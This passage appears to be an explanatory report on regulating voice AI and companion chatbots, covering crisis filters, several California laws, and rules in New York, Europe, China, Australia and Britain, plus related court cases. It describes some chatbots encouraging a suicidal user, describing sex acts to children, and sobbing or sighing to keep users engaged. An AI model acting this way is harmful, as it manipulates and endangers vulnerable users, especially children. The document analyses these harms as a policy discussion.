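When a producer cuts a caller's words from the broadcast, the caller may not notice, because the conversation in the studio continues. With voice AI, the user experiences the interruption.

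False alarms will harm some users more than others. A widow describing her husband's suicide uses many of the same words as someone planning her own, and her voice may shake in the same way. If the AI stops mid-sentence and a recorded voice reads out a helpline number, she may conclude that her grief is not allowed. At the error rates in the example, the filter would wrongly interrupt about 105 people for every conversation it was right to stop. Some would only be annoyed, but those discussing something painful may be less willing to talk about it again, with software or with a person.

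A correct alarm can also do harm if the response is wrong. Suppose the man with the sleeping tablets says that he has taken ten and wants to die. The filter correctly flags the conversation as dangerous, but ending it would leave him alone with the tablets. The argument for ending a call is strongest when the user wants help to hurt other people and the information itself is the danger. OpenAI specifically mentions ending calls for biological and chemical risks, and for self-harm it describes a different procedure that includes offering a crisis helpline. However, its documents do not rule out hanging up on a suicidal user. A company should decide whether to allow that before the call, not leave it to a general risk score.

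On the other hand, if the model itself has begun to encourage the man, each further sentence may make things worse, and an awkward interruption is better than risking his death. The system can stop the model's sentence without ending the call. If the filter runs a few seconds ahead of the speech, the system can discard the harmful words and continue in the same voice from the next natural pause. If it doesn't, the system can break off and say that it made a mistake, so that he doesn't think he caused the interruption. It could then offer to connect him to a crisis line and keep talking to him until somebody there picks up.

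## The rules written for conversational AI in 2025 and 2026

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 243 has required companies that offer companion chatbots in the state to maintain a procedure for users who talk about suicide. The procedure must include a referral to a crisis service, and companies must publish its details. SB 243 is the first of two California laws on these products. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026. The new rules rarely mention sound, so whether they apply to voice AI often depends on a word or two in a definition.

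### California's first law

SB 243 (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The definition covers speech as well as writing, so it probably includes a talking toy that remembers a child from one day to the next.

Voice appears only in an exemption. A stand-alone speaker with a voice assistant is not a companion chatbot, as long as it doesn't sustain a relationship or say things likely to stir the user's emotions. The exemption fits a device that sets timers and reads out the weather. A newer assistant that remembers its owner's divorce and asks how she is coping could lose the exemption, even if its maker never meant to sell a companion. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, from the Future of Privacy Forum,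 describes a similar difficulty with customer service bots, because it is unclear when repeated contact becomes "sustained".

The company must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. Someone who installs an app advertised as an AI companion is unlikely to be misled, so the duty may seldom apply to such apps. It matters more when someone who didn't choose to talk to a machine hears a voice with breaths and hesitations.

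If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose in every case that the chatbot is an AI. It must also remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. A child who talked to a toy from after school until bedtime might hear this reminder once.

The law's protection against sexual content has a larger gap. The company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing a known minor "visual material" of sexually explicit conduct or directly telling the minor to engage in it. A voice that only described sex acts to a 12-year-old would not obviously break this rule. Consumer groups have recorded talking toys doing something close to that.

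From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they have made and what procedures they follow. The office will publish the data. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. A high number could come from a filter that often mistakes a widow's grief for suicidal intent, and companies don't have to report how many suicidal users the filter missed.

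Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal costs, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, but the law doesn't assign an agency to enforce it. California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), a summary for legislators, describes the bill's aim as addressing the risk of emotional manipulation, though the law does not forbid manipulation. The law that followed comes closer to forbidding it, but only for children.

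### Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026 (full text in GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). It places duties on the "operator", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. If the chatbot is in a toy panda, the operator is presumably the toy company, regardless of who trained the model. The law names a responsible party in advance, as a broadcasting licence does.

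An operator must either establish each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. It establishes age mainly from a signal sent by the user's device or app store under a separate law, AB 1043, which takes effect in January 2027 according to the privacy group EPIC. The signal reflects the age the account holder entered, so if a father set up the kitchen speaker, it will indicate an adult even when his daughter is talking. Operators must publish how they identify likely children, but the law does not specifically require them to act on a child's voice. A toy company would do better to treat every user as a child.

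For children, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and its push notifications must be off by default. Sessions are limited to one hour and total use to two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Congress used much the same method in 1989, when it let telephone subscribers lift a default block on sex lines. Time limits work as well for speech as for text, though a company will need to decide how a talking toy should end a session.

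The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour by the chatbot towards children. For example, the chatbot should not encourage self-harm or drinking, claim to be human or capable of emotion, discourage breaks, flatter the child excessively, or encourage them to rely on it for emotional support. It also may not try to diagnose or treat a child unless federal law regulates it as a medical device.

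A voice can do several of these things by tone alone. A toy can discourage breaks by sighing heavily whenever a child says goodbye. The ban on "expressing or simulating romantic interest" is broad enough to cover a flirtatious tone even when the words are harmless, as in a spelling test, but the ban on *claiming* to feel emotion is less likely to cover a voice that only sounds tearful. Companies will struggle to apply even the broader wording to subtle cases, since the two specialists in the experiment by Kim and colleagues could barely agree on whether a voice was warm.

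The new law deals better with sexual speech than SB 243 did. It requires operators to prevent the chatbot from engaging in "obscene matter" with a child, as defined in California's criminal code. That definition includes live or recorded telephone messages sold commercially, so it isn't limited to pictures. But obscenity is a narrow category, and a toy could say much that parents would hate but that isn't obscene.

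If a child seems to be in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, the operator must notify a parent, when this is safe, or give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line. It must then keep any record of the relevant conversations for at least three years. The law does not require the operator to make a record, or to include sound in any record it makes. An operator can therefore store only transcripts, which may omit sounds such as sobbing.

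Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Independent auditors will later check the operator's compliance. The state's attorney general receives a summary of each audit and can request the full report for cause, but that report is confidential, and the public sees only a high-level summary. Ofcom, by contrast, publishes its findings and quotes the offending words. Anyone will be able to report an incident to the operator, and later to the attorney general. These reports could partly replace the complaints that listeners used to make about radio.

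Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue over the crisis procedures, safeguards, settings, AI notices and prohibited behaviours, but not over a missing risk assessment or audit. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. Earlier, stronger versions of the bill, summarised by CalMatters (2026), included punitive damages and a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk to minors.

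| Date | What changes in California |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect, apart from its reports |
| 1 January 2027 | SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, and its own age rules begin |
| 1 July 2027 | SB 1119's risk assessments, settings and other duties towards children begin, as do SB 243's annual reports |
| 1 January 2028 | The attorney general must have a public system for complaints, and operators must have tested their safety controls with children and parents |
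| 1 January 2029 | Large operators must have completed a first audit |
| 1 January 2032 | Audits extend to operators with revenue below $500 million |

These dates leave a gap in the first half of 2027, when the old break-reminder requirement and the old rule on sexual content will have ended but their replacements will not have started. A careful company would keep the reminders on during those months. SB 243's crisis procedure and general AI notice stay in force throughout, as does the right to sue over them.

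### A notice that people have to hear

Suppose a woman talks to a companion chatbot through earphones, with her phone in her pocket, while the app displays "You are talking to an AI" on the screen. SB 243 requires a "clear and conspicuous" notification but does not specify its form, so the company could argue that it complied even though she did not see the message.

A third California law, AB 1609, closes this loophole for customer service. It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). If customers are likely to mistake the chatbot for a person, the business must give the notice "in the medium in which the customer service chatbot interacts" (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026). An AI on the telephone therefore has to speak the notice. Customers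 can also ask aloud for a human, and during business hours the company must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. Adding the same phrase to SB 243 would close the loophole there too.

SB 1119 implicitly requires spoken notices for some children. Its notices to children must come in a "format appropriate to a child", and for a four-year-old who can't read, that has to mean speech. New York State's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, mentions speech explicitly. It requires a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours, but lets the company choose whether the notice is spoken or written.

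New York City has proposed a rule for automated customer service that covers traditional phone menus as well as AI. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* explains that businesses would have to say clearly at the start that the customer is not dealing with a human. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a customer could join the queue for a person in a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent". If nobody was free, the business could let the customer leave a message and promise a reply by a stated time. A business that offered no route to a person would have to prove that it was not deceiving its customers.

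The city would fine a business $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one, according to *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026). It would also require businesses to report each year how many customers came back within 72 hours, which would help identify companies that count every abandoned call as a success. The proposal is not yet law, and the city is accepting comments until 18 December 2026, according to *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (Newsroom America, 2026).

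American radio has a much older rule on spoken disclosure. Since the Radio Act of 1927, a station that is paid to air something has had to announce during the broadcast who paid for it. An ordinary advertisement need only name the product if that makes the sponsor obvious. The FCC requires a televised political advertisement to show its sponsor in letters at least 4% of the picture's height for at least four seconds. It has no comparable standard for the speed or loudness of a radio announcement, which may be why so many are read too fast to follow easily. In 2002 Congress addressed this for political advertisements that no candidate has authorised, by requiring the group that pays to state "in a clearly spoken manner" that it is responsible.

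Regulators still use spoken disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Limit Offshore Customer Service* (2026) describes a 2026 FCC proposal that offshore call centres tell customers at the start of each call that the agent is outside the United States. Customers could then ask for an agent in the United States.

There is good evidence that people notice a spoken AI disclosure when it comes first. In 2019 the marketing researcher Xueming Luo and his colleagues reported an experiment in which a financial company in Asia telephoned more than 6,200 customers to offer them a loan, using human staff for some calls and a voice AI for others. The AI sold as well as the company's skilled staff when it didn't identify itself, but purchases fell by about 80% when it said at the start that it was a machine.

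This result supports disclosure, since many customers evidently cared who was calling. It also shows why a company might mumble the notice or put it at the end. But it doesn't show that reminders help someone who has talked to the same companion for months. She already knows it is software. Another reminder may not make her less attached to it, and could even hurt her if it comes just after she has described her mother's death.

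A spoken notice is over in a few seconds and, like WBAI's warning, is missed by anyone who arrives later, whereas a written one can stay on the screen. Repeating a five-second notice every ten minutes would take less than 1% of a conversation, and the software could wait for a suitable pause. SB 1119 requires companies to repeat the notice "periodically" but sets no interval. It also requires them to test their safety controls on children and parents, and a sensible company would use the same sessions to find out whether children remember the notice.

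### Europe, China, Australia and Britain

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design systems that talk directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The notice must be clear, come no later than the first interaction and meet accessibility requirements. This rule does not mention voice, but a written notice alone would be hard to defend if the user is blind or the product has no screen. The exception for obvious cases will become harder to apply as voices improve, because a company that advertises a lifelike voice can't easily argue that the voice is obviously artificial.

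Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if these impair their ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting people's age, disability or poverty. A companion chatbot that sobbed whenever a lonely user tried to cancel her subscription might well be using a manipulative technique. But a regulator would have to show that the sobbing changed her decision and that the harm was significant, which is much harder than judging a recording against a broadcasting code. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

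The Act is more specific about the user's voice. It regulates systems that infer emotions from biometric data, and its preamble lists a raised voice and whispering as examples of such signs. A business that uses such a system must tell the people exposed to it, and may not use it at work or in schools except for medical or safety reasons. A voice AI may therefore face stricter rules for detecting that a user is crying than for simulating crying itself.

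China has gone furthest in specifying what an AI notice should sound like. Under labelling rules in force since September 2025, providers must mark AI-generated audio with a spoken notice or a rhythmic signal, or put a prominent notice in the interface where people use it. A national standard sets the rhythm as short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". The signal takes about a second and doesn't depend on language, but it only helps people who know what it means. A notice in the interface doesn't help people who are listening with their phone in their pocket.

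China's separate rules on human-like interactive services took effect in July 2026. Its internet regulator's December 2025 draft covered services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users through text, images, audio or video. The draft banned emotional manipulation, required a guardian's consent before a minor used an AI for emotional companionship, and required providers to remind users to pause after two hours, with a pop-up or similar notice. It listed audio as a medium but set no standard for tone. It also required providers to detect users' emotional states and step in when users seemed dependent or their emotions seemed extreme, so companies would have to monitor intimate conversations closely. That monitoring is a serious risk to users because the same regulator censors political speech.

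Australia regulates chatbots mainly by controlling what children can reach. Industry codes that apply to companion chatbots from March 2026 require services to keep children away from sexually explicit material and from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, in some cases by checking ages. A company that breaks a direction to comply can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. The underlying law, the Online Safety Act 2021, defines material to include speech and other sounds, so spoken answers are covered as well as written ones. But the codes restrict subject matter, not tone, and would not stop a chatbot from speaking scornfully to a child about her homework. ACMA's broadcasting codes have a decency rule under which the presenter's manner can be taken into account.

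Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers "oral communications", but it was written chiefly for search engines and services on which users encounter one another's content. A chatbot that talks to one person and doesn't search the internet can fall outside most of its duties. The Act also exempts live, one-to-one spoken conversations between users, which protects private calls. If a court treated a chatbot made by one user as another "user", its speech might be exempt from rules that would apply to its text. In February 2026 the government announced that it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. Those duties would not cover the lawful but abusive tone that Ofcom considered in Jon Gaunt's interview.

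### Who is speaking

All these rules depend partly on whether a chatbot's words are somebody's speech. The best-known American ruling on this is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the federal court in Orlando, Florida. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, alleging among other things that the app was a defective product.

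The company argued that the First Amendment barred Garcia's claims. It said that courts had rejected similar lawsuits over song lyrics and games, and that the app's users had a right to receive its chatbots' words even if no human had written them. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model were expressive. She let most of the claims proceed, ruling that the app could count as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

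Conway declined to decide on a motion to dismiss whether AI output is speech, though some news reports said she had ruled that it is not. She might have reached a different conclusion after hearing evidence, but she never ruled on the question. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on unpublished terms, so no appeal court reviewed her order. Other judges may follow her reasoning but don't have to.

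Two days before Conway's order, a Georgia court decided a defamation case about generated words. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI and lost. The judge thought that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because ChatGPT warned users that it could make mistakes. This defence would be weaker for a voice AI whose only warning was on a screen that the listener wasn't looking at.

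In these cases, the company's claim to full protection for speech is stronger if it can show that somebody chose what the chatbot would express, but showing this weakens its argument that nobody chose the particular answer it is being blamed for. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has ruled out one version of that second argument. According to EPIC, a business that developed, modified or used an AI can no longer defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The person suing still has to prove the rest of the case, including that the AI caused the harm. But in California at least, a company can't treat its voice AI as an independent speaker, as a station might once have wanted to treat a caller.

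A sensible compromise would protect the user's interest in hearing ideas without treating every design choice as an idea. If an adult asks a voice AI for the best arguments against a war, the government should have no more power over the answer than over a pamphlet. Making the voice plead when a child tries to end the conversation is a design choice that has much less to do with ideas.

### Free speech and cost

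AI notice requirements are the easiest of these rules to defend under the First Amendment. American courts usually let the government require businesses to state plain facts about what they sell if the requirement isn't too burdensome, and "this is an AI" is a plain fact.

Adam's Law is more exposed to constitutional challenge. In 2011 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that the state has no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. Flattery is lawful speech, and so is a story in which a robot claims to have feelings. Parents can change the time limits and the memory setting but can't switch off the 14 prohibitions, so a teenager could not rehearse Romeo's part with a companion chatbot playing Juliet, even if her mother approved. Some of the wording is also vague, and an operator can't easily tell when praise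 becomes "disproportionate to the context". The Supreme Court set aside the FCC's findings against Fox and ABC because the broadcasters had not had fair notice.

Defenders of the law can reply that operators only have to take reasonable measures, so one overenthusiastic "Brilliant!" would not be a violation. They can also say that a video game doesn't form a relationship with the player and then ask for money to continue it. These are strong arguments for the bans on soliciting purchases, discouraging breaks and hiding conversations from parents, but weaker ones for the ban on romance, which would be easier to defend with an exception for fiction a parent has allowed.

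The risk assessment could face a challenge too. California had earlier required online businesses to assess how their services might harm children, and a federal appeals court found that this probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions about harmful content. In 2026 the state repealed that requirement (Frankfurt Kurnit, *California Legislation*, 2026) but ordered new assessments from chatbot operators. The new rule has a better chance of surviving because it covers a company's own product rather than other people's posts. But that distinction will matter less if judges decide that a chatbot's output is the company's speech.

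Businesses have objected mostly to cost. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, called an earlier version of the customer service bill "vastly infeasible and onerous". Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised the bill's requirement to connect customers to a human within five minutes. The office of the bill's author, Assemblymember Zbur (2026), answered in May that delays can keep people from medicines and other essential services. The final law gives businesses 15 minutes to connect customers, accepts a good-faith effort and excuses emergencies, but keeps customers' right to ask for a person.

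In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots because he feared it would in effect ban minors from using them. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then worked on a ballot measure but dropped it in favour of ordinary legislation, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. SB 1119 built on that proposal, though some of the bill's supporters still wanted it to be stronger. Newsom signed it, saying that "[i]nnovation comes with responsibility" (MLex, *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026).

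The objection about innovation has some merit. The definition of a companion chatbot is broad enough to include some general assistants, so a blind teenager who does her homework by voice could reach the two-hour limit before she finishes, unless a parent has linked an account and changed it. Audits also cost a small company proportionately more than a large one, which is presumably why the law postpones them until 2032 for operators with revenue below $500 million. But most makers of AI toys probably fall below that threshold, and their customers are the youngest and least able to complain. A threshold based on how many children use the product, with a cheaper audit for small companies, would fit the risk better.
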